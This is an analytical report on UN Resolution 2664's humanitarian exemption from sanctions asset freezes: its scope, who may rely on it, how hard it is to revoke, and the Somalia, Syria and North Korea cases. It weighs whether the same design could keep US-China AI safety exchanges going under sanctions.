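# UN humanitarian exemptions from sanctions as a model for protecting AI safety exchanges

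## What sanctions exemptions are and why AI safety exchanges might need one

A humanitarian exemption allows relief work that economic sanctions would otherwise prohibit. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts such work from the asset freezes in all current and future UN sanctions regimes. The United States and the European Union soon added matching exemptions to their own sanctions. The same design might suit contact between rival states about AI safety, which governments could want to continue even while they sanction each other. Whether it would suit depends on what sanctions forbid and how exemptions end.

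### Regimes and freezes

A sanctions regime is a set of sanctions with its own legal basis, targets and rules. The legal basis for UN regimes is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, and in particular Article 41, which lets the UN Security Council enforce its decisions by measures short of force. Researchers at Harvard Law School counted fifteen UN regimes in March 2023, each administered by its own committee, and fourteen of them included an asset freeze. The most politically sensitive is the 1267 regime against ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida, named after Resolution 1267 of 1999. Everyone on its list faces an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. The UN Security Council (2026) announced amendments to the list in September 2026.

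States and the EU also impose autonomous sanctions, which don't need a Security Council decision. According to the Council of the EU's *Types of sanctions the EU adopts*, the EU copies every UN regime into EU law, tightens some, and adds autonomous regimes that usually run for twelve months. The Council of the EU adopts them unanimously. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most sanctions. Any sanctions between the United States and China would be autonomous, since each can veto a Security Council resolution against itself.

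An asset freeze imposes two obligations on states. The first, as Gillard (2017) explains in *Humanitarian Action and Non-state Armed Groups*, is to freeze any property that a listed person owns or controls. At least under the US rules that OFAC describes, the owner keeps title but cannot sell or move the property without permission. This obligation mostly concerns the banks that hold the money. The second is to stop anyone from making funds or economic resources available to the listed person, directly or indirectly, so it applies to anyone who pays for something.

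### How a freeze reaches a clinic

Suppose the Security Council lists an armed group that governs a district, and an aid agency runs a clinic there. The agency's truck pays a toll at the group's checkpoint. The district office, which the group now staffs, charges the agency a tax. The clinic buys its electricity from a utility whose manager answers to the group. Each payment puts money in the hands of the listed group, or of a body that the group may control, so each may breach the second half of the freeze. Medicine that fighters steal from the storeroom could count as well. (Aid workers call this diversion: aid ending up with someone other than its intended recipients.)

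Gillard notes that sanctions offenses usually carry strict liability, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the accused wanted to support the group. Courts also often have jurisdiction over their country's nationals abroad, so the agency's driver may break their home country's law by paying a toll overseas.

This is roughly what UK aid agencies faced in Gaza, where they had to pay taxes and utility bills to municipal authorities under Hamas, a group on the UK's sanctions list. In *Independent review of the operation of the Counter-Terrorism (International Sanctions) (EU Exit)*, Hall (2023), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, doubted that the freeze reaches a ministry or town council merely because a listed group governs it. The High Court had tentatively taken the same view in a case about Russia. But the government's enforcement guidance did not address the point,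 so an agency might learn only when it was prosecuted that the prosecutor read the law differently. Hall thought the government could clarify the law and that agencies should not have to take the risk.

### The damage before 2022

Burniske and Modirzadeh (2017), in *Pilot Empirical Survey Study on the Impact of Counterterrorism Measures*, tried to measure how often counterterrorism measures stopped aid. They sent an online survey of about thirty questions, available in four languages, to some 175 humanitarian organizations and a working group of about 110 people, and shared it through professional networks. By November 2016 they had about 500 responses from nearly 50 countries and territories. Of those who answered the question, 69 percent said that counterterrorism measures had chilled or curtailed their work, 19 percent saw no change, and 9 percent thought their work had improved. Thirty-eight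 percent said their organization had dropped, altered or stopped activities because of these laws. One respondent described not exploring work in ISIS-held northern Syria because it would have meant contacting ISIS representatives.

The sample was not random, and people with a grievance are more likely to fill in a survey about it. The questions also covered all counterterrorism law, including criminal law, so the figures don't show the effect of asset freezes alone. The 38 percent figure is probably more useful because it counts decisions, while the 69 percent figure may partly count impressions.

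A second survey has a better sample but covers only financial services. For *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), the Charity & Security Network telephoned randomly selected US charities and found that two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had trouble with their banks. Late wire transfers were the most common complaint, at 37 percent. When money could not move in time, 42 percent carried cash, even though the rules are meant to keep money traceable. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* describes a charity that in 2015 could not pay for fuel to power a Syrian hospital because the transfer took too long.

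Much of this is overcompliance, where banks, suppliers or donors refuse to do what the law allows because they fear liability or bad publicity. An Oxfam adviser quoted by the Charity & Security Network observed that regulators "impose steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance." Eckert (2022), in *Counterterrorism, sanctions and financial access challenges*, found that donors also routinely wrote sanctions conditions into their grant contracts, which moved the legal risk onto the aid groups without telling them clearly what to do about it.

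The worst case was Somalia, where famine was approaching in 2010. Chatham House's *Recommendations for Reducing Tensions in the Interplay Between Sanctions, Counterterrorism Measures* (2022) reports that some organizations feared that saving lives in areas under the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab would breach both UN sanctions and US law. The Security Council exempted aid from the UN asset freeze that year, but the United States did not copy the exemption into its own law. *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win* (Crystal, 2023) reports that organizations still feared US prosecution. The famine killed 258,000 people. Drought, war and al-Shabaab's rule all contributed, so nobody can say how many of those deaths the sanctions caused.

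### Three kinds of permission

An exemption, or carve-out, takes a class of activity outside a prohibition, so no one has to ask permission. For example, an aid agency can pay a toll that sanctions would otherwise prohibit and continue its work.

Under case-by-case approval, an organization must apply to a committee or agency for permission for each project or transaction. The UN's Yemen sanctions regime worked this way. From February 2020, its committee could exempt an activity if it judged that aid organizations needed the exemption, but Eckert found that by December 2021 the committee's website still gave no procedure for applying. Even where a procedure exists, one approval is rarely enough. Gillard points out that an aid organization may need separate licenses from the state where it is registered, the states whose citizens it employs, the states its trucks cross, and sometimes the country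 that made a component of its equipment.

(UN documents also use "exemption" for something else. A government can ask the UN Security Council to release some of a listed person's frozen money for basic expenses. That helps the listed person, and does nothing for civilians who happen to live under a listed group.)

The general license, an American instrument, falls between the two. OFAC publishes an authorization, and anyone who meets its terms may use it without applying. To an aid agency this feels like an exemption, but the prohibition remains in law, and OFAC can reimpose it by withdrawing the authorization. Hall draws a similar distinction in UK law, where the Treasury can turn licenses on and off as circumstances change, but changing an exception in the regulations takes legislation and therefore involves Parliament. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in ordinary times, but in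 a crisis it could determine whether the permission lasts more than a few days.

### AI safety exchanges

An AI safety exchange is contact between researchers or officials from different countries about preventing AI accidents, misuse or loss of control. It may be a workshop, shared test results, or a notice that something has gone wrong. The most important exchanges for this report are between the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI.

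Several AI safety exchanges took place in 2025. In January, the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out with an advisory panel that included nominees from about thirty governments, among them the United States and China. In April, more than a hundred researchers from eleven countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and drew up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list of research problems on which even competitors have reason to cooperate. In July, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, was held in Shanghai, where Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award, signed a statement on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

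These were meetings and documents, and their practical needs were ordinary: flights, hotel rooms, a venue, perhaps some computing time. None involved one government giving its test results to a rival's officials.

A government in a crisis could cut off AI safety exchanges without considering AI safety at all. Suppose it freezes the assets of a foreign university because the university does military research. A workshop organizer who wants to refund a professor's airfare now has to ask whether the money benefits the university. It plainly does if the university bought the ticket, but the answer is less clear if the professor did. A gift of computing time to the professor's laboratory raises the same problem, since a freeze can cover intangible assets as well as cash. The organizer is in much the same position as the agency with the Gaza electricity bill, but has less reason to persist, because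 nobody goes hungry if a workshop is cancelled. Other laws, including export controls, can have the same effect as a freeze.

Governments can also end an exchange directly. In August 2022, China suspended its climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The suspension did not require sanctions law, and no exemption would have prevented it, because an exemption removes a prohibition but cannot make officials talk. An exemption might still protect people who want to talk, and whose governments have not told them to stop, from measures aimed at other targets.

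### Four ways an exemption can end

To protect AI safety exchanges, an exemption has to outlast the crisis. An exemption can end because it expires, someone revokes it, new sanctions fall outside it, or people stop relying on it. We need to know which of these the humanitarian model prevents, and whether it would also prevent them for AI researchers.

The simplest difference between exemptions is whether they expire. The Somalia exemption of 2010 ran for twelve months, and aid agencies depended on renewals until the Security Council made it indefinite in 2020. An exemption with no expiry date is called a standing exemption, and it stays in force until someone acts to end it. A temporary one lapses if governments can't agree to renew it, which often happens in a crisis.

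How easily an exemption can be revoked depends on who can make the decision and how many others have to consent. A single ministry can revoke one in a day, but a legislature or an international body is slower, and some of its members may want to keep it.

The third danger is that an exemption can stay intact but fail to protect aid because the same group is listed under a second regime that has no exemption. Before 2022 the Somalia exemption covered only the Somalia regime, and the 1267 regime had no exemption for aid. Had the Security Council added al-Shabaab to the 1267 list, the same checkpoint toll would have been lawful under one UN regime and forbidden under the other. Many states resisted that listing because it might harm aid, according to the Global Observatory's *Milestone in the Security Council* (2022). A cross-regime exemption, which applies in the same terms to many regimes,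 closes this gap, but only for the kinds of measure it names, which in Resolution 2664 are asset freezes.

Disuse is the hardest problem to legislate against. The Security Council exempted aid to Afghanistan from the asset freeze on the Taliban in December 2021. Four months later, with the exemption still in force, Crystal reports that the UN human rights office saw "no significant progress" in the flow of money into the country. The office put most of the blame on banks that still would not carry payments and on the US freeze of Afghan assets abroad. Even with a good exemption, a workshop could likewise fall through if the organizer's bank delays the venue payment until the date has passed.

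## What Resolution 2664 permits, for whom and on what conditions

Paragraph 1 of Resolution 2664 contains the whole exemption in a single sentence of about two hundred words. The next six paragraphs cover how long the exemption lasts, whether it takes precedence over earlier resolutions, what aid agencies should do in return, and who monitors its use. *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime* (Konstandakis) reprints all seven paragraphs with questions for law students. Anyone who relies on paragraph 1 must show that the Council listed their type of conduct, that the conduct serves one of two purposes, and that the aid comes from an organization in one of the categories the Council named.

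### Conduct and purpose

The Council exempted two kinds of conduct. One is "the provision, processing or payment of funds, other financial assets, or economic resources." The word "processing" covers banks, which pass on an agency's money without giving any of their own. The other is "the provision of goods and services," so a wholesaler can sell a clinic medicine or fuel, and a hospital can train the clinic's nurses. The Somalia exemption of 2010 was narrower and covered only payments for "urgently needed" aid.

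The conduct must also be "necessary" for either "the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance" or "other activities that support basic human needs." The Council defined neither phrase and noted in the preamble only that needs differ from place to place.

A cautious official might read "basic human needs" as food, water, shelter and medicine. A more generous one could start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to an adequate standard of living, and add schools, sanitation and replacement identity papers for refugees. The phrase "other activities that support basic human needs" matters most in long wars, where much of the work isn't emergency relief. Repairing a water plant, for example, may take years. The word "timely" doesn't exclude such repairs, because it applies only to humanitarian assistance. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended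 Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre 2024) reports that humanitarian exemptions have made it possible to restore water and electricity systems in Yemen.

The vagueness of "basic human needs" lets the exemption cover situations its drafters never considered. It also leaves a bank's compliance officer to decide whether a school supports such a need, and an officer who is unsure can refuse the payment. A workshop on AI safety would not qualify, even on the most generous reading.

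### Who can rely on it

The Council limited who may deliver the aid, but it did not limit who may help them do it. A bank, a trucking company, an insurer or a private donor can rely on paragraph 1 if its help is necessary for aid by one of these:

- the United Nations, with its funds, programs and specialized agencies
- other international organizations
- humanitarian organizations that have observer status at the UN General Assembly, and their members, which brings in the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies
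- non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that have government or multilateral funding and take part in a UN response plan, a UN appeal or a "cluster," a group in which aid agencies working on, say, health or shelter coordinate under the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA)
- the employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of all these, while they act in that role
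- anyone else whom a sanctions committee adds for its own regime

The last category lets the committees extend the exemption to others, but the Council set no criteria or deadline for adding them, so a committee can comply without ever adding anyone. Committees also decide by consensus, so one member can block an addition.

The list is most restrictive for NGOs, which must have both public funding and a place in the UN system. Many small charities have neither. The United Arab Emirates voted for the resolution but warned that "some genuine humanitarian organizations may be left out," and asked for regular reviews of how it worked in practice.

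The Council could have exempted humanitarian work without listing who may carry it out. Its exemption for Afghanistan, adopted a year earlier and left in force by Resolution 2664, covers humanitarian assistance and activities that support basic human needs without naming eligible providers. The list in Resolution 2664 was probably one of the concessions needed to cover every sanctions regime at once. It excludes organizations the UN doesn't know by relying on a membership roll the UN already had, and AI safety researchers have no equivalent roll.

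### What "permitted" requires of states

Under paragraph 1, the exempt conduct and aid "are permitted and are not a violation" of the UN's asset freezes. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter and used the word "decides," so the paragraph binds every UN member. As Debarre points out, states therefore have to write the exemption into the national rules that implement UN sanctions.

The words "not a violation" mean that a state may not punish an aid agency for breaching the UN freeze if the agency stayed within paragraph 1. The effect of "permitted" is less clear. Lawyers usually assume that each word of a legal text has an effect. On that assumption, states must also not impede the conduct, and may even have to remove obstacles to it. For example, a finance ministry that demands a license for every transfer into territory under a listed group would not be treating the transfers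 as violations, but it would hardly be permitting them either. A state that reads "permitted" as adding nothing could keep such a licensing rule and still claim to comply.

The start of the paragraph leaves a similar gap. The exemption is "without prejudice" to the duty to freeze what listed people own, so that part of the freeze stays in place. If the only fuel depot in a district belongs to a listed businessman and a state has frozen it, an aid agency may pay for fuel, but the Council did not settle whether anyone can release it. Arguably, the state has to unfreeze as much as the aid requires, because otherwise it isn't permitting the aid.

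The largest uncertainty is how paragraph 1 affects other counterterrorism law. Under paragraph 4, paragraph 1 overrides earlier resolutions wherever they conflict, and the Council did not limit this to resolutions about sanctions. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requires every state to ban providing funds to people who commit terrorist acts, whether or not they are on a UN list. If paragraph 1 overrides that duty, it would also protect aid agencies from many terrorist-financing laws. *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures* (Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh, 2024) treats the question as unsettled.

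The preamble gives some reason to doubt the wider reading. In it, the Council recalled a 2019 resolution that requires states to make it a serious crime to knowingly fund terrorists "for any purpose," and gave no sign of wanting to change that requirement. On aid, it recalled only that the same resolution urged states to take the effect on humanitarian work into account. So a driver who pays a toll at a checkpoint may be safe under the asset freeze but still face a charge of financing terrorism.

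### What the exemption leaves in place

Resolution 2664 covers asset freezes and nothing else. Arms embargoes, travel bans and bans on trade in particular goods all continue as before.

That matters in North Korea, where UN sanctions also forbid the supply of whole categories of goods, including machinery and most metals. An agency may now pay a North Korean supplier who has links to a listed entity, but it must still ask the sanctions committee before shipping in a water pump. The committee updated its guidelines for such requests in June 2023, six months after the Council adopted the exemption.

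Resolution 2664 does not lift travel bans. If a listed man runs a district's health office, an aid agency can pay the office's fees, but he cannot fly abroad to a meeting about vaccination unless the sanctions committee agrees. Monitors of the 1267 regime reported six requests to let Ahmad al-Sharaa travel while he was Syria's president but still on the list, where he remained until November 2025 (UN Security Council, 2026). The committee granted all six, but we can infer little from a president's case about how it would treat a district health officer.

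The Council knew about these gaps, and in paragraph 7 it asked the Secretary-General to report within nine months on the harm that its other measures do to civilians, and to consider more standing exemptions. According to the resulting UN report, 339 million people needed humanitarian aid in 2023, and a third of them lived in countries under UN sanctions. When the Council returned to the subject in December 2024, the exemption still covered only asset freezes, according to the Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024).

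This limit would hurt AI researchers more than aid workers. Most aid workers are not on a sanctions list, and they mainly need to spend money. A safety workshop needs people to cross borders, and a joint test of a model may need hardware or software that is subject to export controls.

### What the Council asked for in return

In paragraph 3 the Council asked those who rely on the exemption to "use reasonable efforts to minimize" any benefit to listed people, including by strengthening their checks on partners and suppliers. The wording is mild, because it does not ask aid agencies to prevent such benefits altogether or order states to enforce the request.

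In Resolution 2664's main change of policy, the Council accepted that sanctioned groups would get some benefit from aid and asked agencies only to keep it down. Debarre distinguishes diversion from incidental benefits, which a group gets from the predictable costs of working in a place, such as the taxes, fees and repairs that an agency cannot avoid if the group runs the town. Paragraph 3 of the resolution covers both.

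Paragraph 3 requests that agencies make reasonable efforts to minimize prohibited benefits to sanctioned parties, but the Council did not say what happens to an agency that makes no effort. Since this is only a request, the agency probably keeps the exemption, although its donors may object.

In December 2024 the Council tightened the language for the 1267 regime only. Agencies working under that regime should now use reasonable efforts to "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to listed groups. The phrase is a compromise, since "or in any event minimize" removes most of the strictness that "eliminate" adds. The Global Observatory expects the change to lead to more spending on risk management and more information sharing with governments.

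Under paragraph 5, the UN Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, briefs each relevant sanctions committee once a year on any money or goods that reached listed people, any diversion, the precautions agencies take, and the obstacles they still meet. Agencies have sixty days to answer the Coordinator's questions. According to IASC, the forum in which the UN and other aid organizations coordinate, OCHA's country offices collect the information together with the agencies working there. The committees therefore learn about diversion largely from the agencies whose aid was diverted.

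Those people have reasons to be careful. ICVA's *UN Security Council Resolution 2664* (2025), a guide from a network of NGOs, covers the risks that reporting may pose to them. One possible risk is that an agency's record of every toll it paid also documents payments to a terrorist group, which not every country's criminal law excuses.

Under paragraph 6, the committees and their expert panels monitor the exemption, including the risk of diversion. The Council also directed each committee to publish guidance for states. Debarre found that six had done so by November 2024: those for Libya, North Korea, al-Shabaab, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. The 1267, Yemen and Sudan committees had not. The missing guidance mattered because banks are most nervous about these places.

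### A transfer to a clinic

Suppose a Belgian medical charity runs a clinic in an eastern Congolese town controlled by the March 23 Movement (M23), an armed group under UN sanctions. The Belgian government funds the charity, which takes part in the UN's response plan for the country. The charity wants to move $40,000 from its bank in Brussels to its account at a Congolese bank, to spend on nurses, medicine, electricity and a business tax that M23's administration collects.

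| Test | The clinic's transfer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the obstacle a UN asset freeze? | The tax would put money in M23's hands, which the freeze forbids | Yes |
| Did the Council list this conduct? | The charity pays funds, and both banks process them | Yes |
| Is it necessary for aid or basic needs? | The clinic treats patients, and cannot open without staff, power and a tax receipt | Yes |
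| Does a named kind of organization deliver the aid? | The charity is a publicly funded NGO in a UN response plan | Yes |
| Is it acting in that role? | The money goes to the clinic and not to some other business | Yes |

The transfer, including the tax, is lawful under the UN freeze. The charity should still make reasonable efforts to limit how much M23 benefits. It could check that other businesses pay the same rate, ask for a receipt, and buy the medicine directly instead of giving cash to the local health office. The case is realistic, since Debarre reports that humanitarian organizations support health facilities in M23 areas and move medicine across the front line.

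Suppose the same charity had never joined the response plan, or any other UN appeal or cluster. The transfer would fail the fourth test because the charity would not be one of the organizations the Council named, even though its patients, nurses, tax bill and government grant were unchanged. The banks would lose their protection too, because they may process payments only for aid by one of those organizations.

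That doesn't make the whole transfer illegal. Nurses' wages don't become M23's money merely because the nurses live in territory it controls. But the tax plainly benefits M23, and the charity has no more legal protection for it than aid agencies had before the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 in 2022.

The charity can qualify for the exemption by joining the health cluster, becoming the implementing partner of a UN agency, or asking the sanctions committee to add it to the list. The first two routes are much easier and are decided by aid officials, who have no particular reason to refuse. In Afghanistan the charity would not need any of these routes, because the exemption there has no list of organizations.

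The bank in Brussels has a harder job than it appears from the table. It can see the transfer's amount and destination, but not whether the charity belongs to a cluster or whether the clinic needs the electricity. It has to ask, then decide whether to believe the answer. The bank earns a few dollars in fees on a $40,000 transfer, so refusing it may be cheaper than checking.

### India's objection and the evidence since

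The United States and Ireland drafted the resolution, and the Council adopted it on December 9, 2022, by fourteen votes to none. India, which held the Council's presidency that month, abstained, and its ambassador, Ruchira Kamboj, later explained why.

At the UN Security Council's *9214th meeting* (2022), Kamboj, speaking for India, said that terrorist groups in India's neighborhood, some of them on the UN's own list, had turned themselves into humanitarian organizations to escape sanctions, and used this cover to raise money and recruit fighters. She spoke of "proven instances" but named none. India had asked for strict reporting standards and a more active role for the Monitoring Team, the experts who monitor the 1267 sanctions regime. She regretted that the final text did not fully provide them.

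India had concerns about including the 1267 regime. According to the Global Observatory, China, France, Kenya and Russia did too, and the Council responded by initially limiting the exemption for that regime to two years.

The list of organizations answers part of the objection, because a front charity cannot use the exemption just by calling itself humanitarian. It would need public funding and a place in a UN plan, and Debarre states that the exemption does not protect sham organizations. But the list also includes "implementing partners" and "grantees", and a large agency in a war zone may have dozens of local partners. A front group that passed itself off as one of them would be getting money from an agency that was acting lawfully. Whether that happens depends on how well the agency checks its partners, which is why India cared so much about reporting.

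Debarre wrote in November 2024 that there was "no reported evidence" that the exemption had led to diversion or to a significant rise in incidental benefits. Aid organizations, states and UN sanctions experts all gave that account. The lack of reported evidence carries some weight because states that had doubted the exemption had two years to produce a bad case, with a vote on the 1267 regime coming up.

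Still, the claim is narrower than it sounds, as Sudan best illustrates. The United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee Concerning Sudan Receives Briefing* summarizes what an OCHA official told the committee in November 2024. OCHA had received no report that aid under Resolution 2664 had gone to listed people or that they had diverted any. But it "did not rule out" that listed people had benefited indirectly from "existing incidents of aid diversion." So diversion did occur in Sudan, but OCHA had no report tying it to anyone on the UN list.

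That gap is hard to close because when armed men take a truckload of flour, the driver rarely learns who ends up selling it. The agency may report a theft by unknown men, which then never appears in the figures for listed groups. Debarre also calls the aid sector's old attitude to such losses "don't ask, don't tell," and credits the resolution with making people more open. If that is right, reports of diversion could rise after 2022 even if diversion itself fell.

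The Monitoring Team is more independent of the aid agencies, but its reports do not settle the matter. Its February 2026 report to the UN Security Council covers the second half of 2025. The section on how states carried out the asset freeze says only that there were five exemption requests, and does not mention aid diversion. The team relies on what member states tell it, so the omission could mean that states saw no problem or that none of them was looking for one.

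Finding out whether the exemption increased diversion would require comparing losses in the same places before and after December 2022, which neither Debarre nor OCHA does. Without that comparison, the evidence counts against India's more alarming prediction, that terrorist groups would take "full advantage" of the exemption, because someone would probably have noticed large-scale abuse, but it is much weaker evidence against small, steady diversion.

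In December 2024 the Council voted unanimously to keep the exemption for the 1267 regime. India's term had ended, so the vote does not show that India changed its mind. The new text does reflect some of India's concerns, as it refers to reports that ISIL, Al-Qaida and their affiliates had used non-profit organizations as fronts.

### What China and Russia objected to

China and Russia both voted for the resolution but complained that it left out the sanctions they considered most important, unilateral ones (called autonomous sanctions in this report). China's representative, Geng Shuang, told the Council that these sanctions and the "long-arm jurisdiction of some countries" pose the greatest legal and political risks to aid agencies. He asked those countries to follow the spirit of the resolution and stop imposing such sanctions. He also warned that exemptions must not become an excuse to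 keep old sanctions in place forever.

Russia's representative, Anna Evstigneeva, focused on secondary sanctions, which penalize outsiders for dealing with a target. Using North Korea as her example, she said that suppliers and shippers turn down contracts for aid that the Council has allowed, insurers won't cover the cargo, and banks refuse the payment, all because they fear Western penalties. She called the resolution's scope "fairly limited."

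Both governments had their own reasons to say this. Russia was under heavy Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, and Evstigneeva used part of her speech to complain about them. China also imposes autonomous sanctions and had sanctioned Nancy Pelosi four months earlier. The United States and the EU reject Russia and China's broader legal claim that only the Security Council may impose sanctions.

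Resolution 2664 does not apply to autonomous sanctions. If a charity's dollar payment passes through a New York bank, US law applies to it whatever the Council has decided, and only the US can change that. As Debarre notes, the resolution did not require the matching US and EU exemptions. The US and the EU chose to add them, each in its own legal form.

This is the more important part for AI safety exchanges, because a UN exemption with the same wording as paragraph 1 would not apply to sanctions between the United States and China. China's position in the debate is still somewhat useful. Geng reminded the Council that China had proposed a standing exemption for humanitarian work in February 2022, ten months before the vote. So Beijing has already accepted that some work should continue under sanctions without anyone having to apply for permission, though it did so for food and medicine,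 under sanctions that it can veto.

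## Why the UN exemption is hard to revoke

The Security Council can end the humanitarian exemption at any time, but only by adopting another resolution. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a resolution on anything except procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member that abstains does not block the resolution. Galbraith (2015) points out in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that this makes resolutions hard to undo as well as hard to pass.

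The voting rule favors whatever is already in force. Repealing an exemption that has no expiry date takes nine votes, and any one of the five permanent members can veto the repeal. Seven members without a veto can also block it by declining to vote for it. An exemption that expires is easier to end, because its supporters need nine votes to renew it and any permanent member can veto the renewal.

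### Somalia and Syria

The Council renewed its Somalia exemption of March 2010 nine times between 2011 and 2019, usually for about a year, before it dropped the end date in November 2020. No permanent member had much to gain from stopping food shipments to Somalia, so none used the expiry dates as leverage.

Russia used its veto power to restrict UN aid deliveries to Syria. These deliveries relied on a Security Council authorization rather than a sanctions exemption, but the voting rule was the same. In July 2014 the Council allowed UN agencies to bring aid through four border crossings without the consent of Bashar al-Assad's government, but only until a set end date. Russia, Assad's ally, disliked the arrangement and could demand cuts each time it came up for renewal. By July 2020 only one crossing was left, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, which served the rebel-held northwest.

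The authorization for UN aid deliveries through Bab al-Hawa expired on July 10, 2023. The next day, Russia vetoed a proposal from Brazil and Switzerland to extend it for nine months. Thirteen Council members had voted in favor, and China abstained. Russia then proposed a six-month extension, but only China voted with it. UN trucks did not use the crossing again until September, after Assad's government gave its own consent, which it could withdraw.

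If the 2014 authorization had had no end date, Russia would have needed nine votes to stop the trucks, and it had only two. But Russia might have blocked an open-ended authorization in 2014. Galbraith notes that members hesitate to pass what they can't later undo. An end date reassures them, so it may have made the Syrian authorization possible to adopt, even though it also made the authorization easy to end.

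### The odds of repeated renewal

The risk of losing an exemption accumulates with each renewal vote. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an exemption comes up for renewal every year and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing. The chance that it survives ten renewals is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If one of the ten votes falls in a crisis year, when the chance of passing is only 50 percent, the chance of surviving all ten drops to 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 32 percent.

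| Illustrative design, over ten years | No crisis | One crisis year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly renewal, 95% each time, 50% in a crisis | 60% | 32% |
| Renewal every two years, same odds | 77% | 41% |
| No expiry, 1% chance of repeal a year, none in a crisis | 90% | 91% |

Renewing an exemption less often improves its chance of survival, but a single vote during a crisis still accounts for most of the risk. Crises can also last longer than a year. If two of the ten yearly votes fell in crisis years, the exemption's chance of surviving all ten would be about 17 percent.

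The calculation treats each vote as independent, which is too simple. A renewal becomes routine after it has passed several times, and this probably helped the Somalia exemption.

The more important assumption, in the last row, is that a crisis makes repeal impossible. This is reasonable if the crisis divides the permanent members, because one of them will then want to keep the exemption, if only to frustrate the others. But some crises unite them. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, its sweeping order against terrorist financing, seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If the chance of repeal in the table's crisis year were 50 percent, the standing exemption would have about a 46 percent chance of lasting the decade. The humanitarian exemption is probably most at risk after an attack by a group that all five permanent members regard as an enemy, especially if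 aid money turned out to have paid for the attack.

A quarrel between the United States and China would divide the permanent members. The design is attractive for AI safety exchanges because two governments too hostile to agree on renewing an exemption could not agree to repeal it either. This protection works only if repeal requires the consent of both.

### North Korea

The Council has used both designs in its North Korea regime. The sanctions have no end date, but the Council had to renew the mandate of its expert monitoring panel every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed. According to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, though some Council members feel it lacks the authority of a body the Council created.

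The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force, although Russia and China would like to ease them. In the General Assembly debate on Russia's veto, China's representative argued that sanctions must not be "carved in stone" (Global Issues, *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*, 2024). But lifting them would take a resolution, which the United States could veto.

Aid to North Korea often depends on neither design, because many projects involve banned goods and still need case-by-case approval from the sanctions committee. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and it decides by consensus, so even the ten without a veto in the Council can each block an item such as a water pump. A member can also stall a project without voting against it, by placing a hold on the application and leaving it in place.

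The United States seems to have done this for much of 2025. On February 5, 2026, the committee approved 17 aid projects that had been waiting since the first half of 2025, according to a diplomatic source quoted in Kim's *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea* (2026). Asia Business Daily reported that international bodies such as UNICEF and the World Health Organization ran eight of them, South Korean bodies five, and groups based elsewhere four. The supplies included nutrition products, medical equipment and water purification systems, according to Dhaka Tribune's *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026).

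CEPR's *Sanctions Watch* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington had "frozen approvals for months" because it worried about diversion. Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026) that the United States had lifted its hold on the 17 applications in February. Russia has an interest in blaming Washington, but its account agrees with the American one.

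The reason for the change of mind is less certain. Analysts quoted by CEPR thought it signaled that President Trump wanted talks with Kim Jong Un, and one called it a "low-cost, high-optics maneuver." If they are right, the projects were held up by American diplomacy as well as by worries about diversion. Approvals did not become routine afterwards. On September 18, 2026, the committee let a US charity send equipment for children with developmental disabilities, which Reddy (2026), in *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children*, described as the first exemption it had confirmed in four months.

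Other members use holds too. Security Council Report says China and Russia apparently placed a hold on an American request to list seven ships for breaking the sanctions. If AI safety exchanges needed approval from a committee that included both the United States and China, either country could block a workshop the same way, without giving a reason.

### The default in paragraph 4

Before 2022, a UN sanctions regime exempted aid only if the negotiators had written an exemption into it. Paragraph 4 of Resolution 2664 reversed this by applying the exemption to "all future asset freezes imposed or renewed by this Council" unless the Council makes "an explicit decision" to the contrary. The exemption therefore applies even if the drafters of a new freeze forget about aid. To drop it, they have to say so in the text, defend that choice to the other delegations and avoid a veto from any of the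 five permanent members.

The default exemption is weakest when the Council creates a new sanctions regime. Suppose France wants to freeze the assets of a new armed group, and the United States will agree only if the resolution does not exempt humanitarian aid. France can veto the resolution, but then it loses the freeze. If someone instead proposed to repeal the exemption for an existing regime, France could veto the proposal without giving up anything it wants.

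Paragraph 4 also covers renewed freezes, which matters because the exemption has no expiry date but many UN freezes do. In November 2026, the Council extended the Yemen asset freeze and travel ban by a year, to November 14, 2027 (Xinhua, *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions*, 2026).

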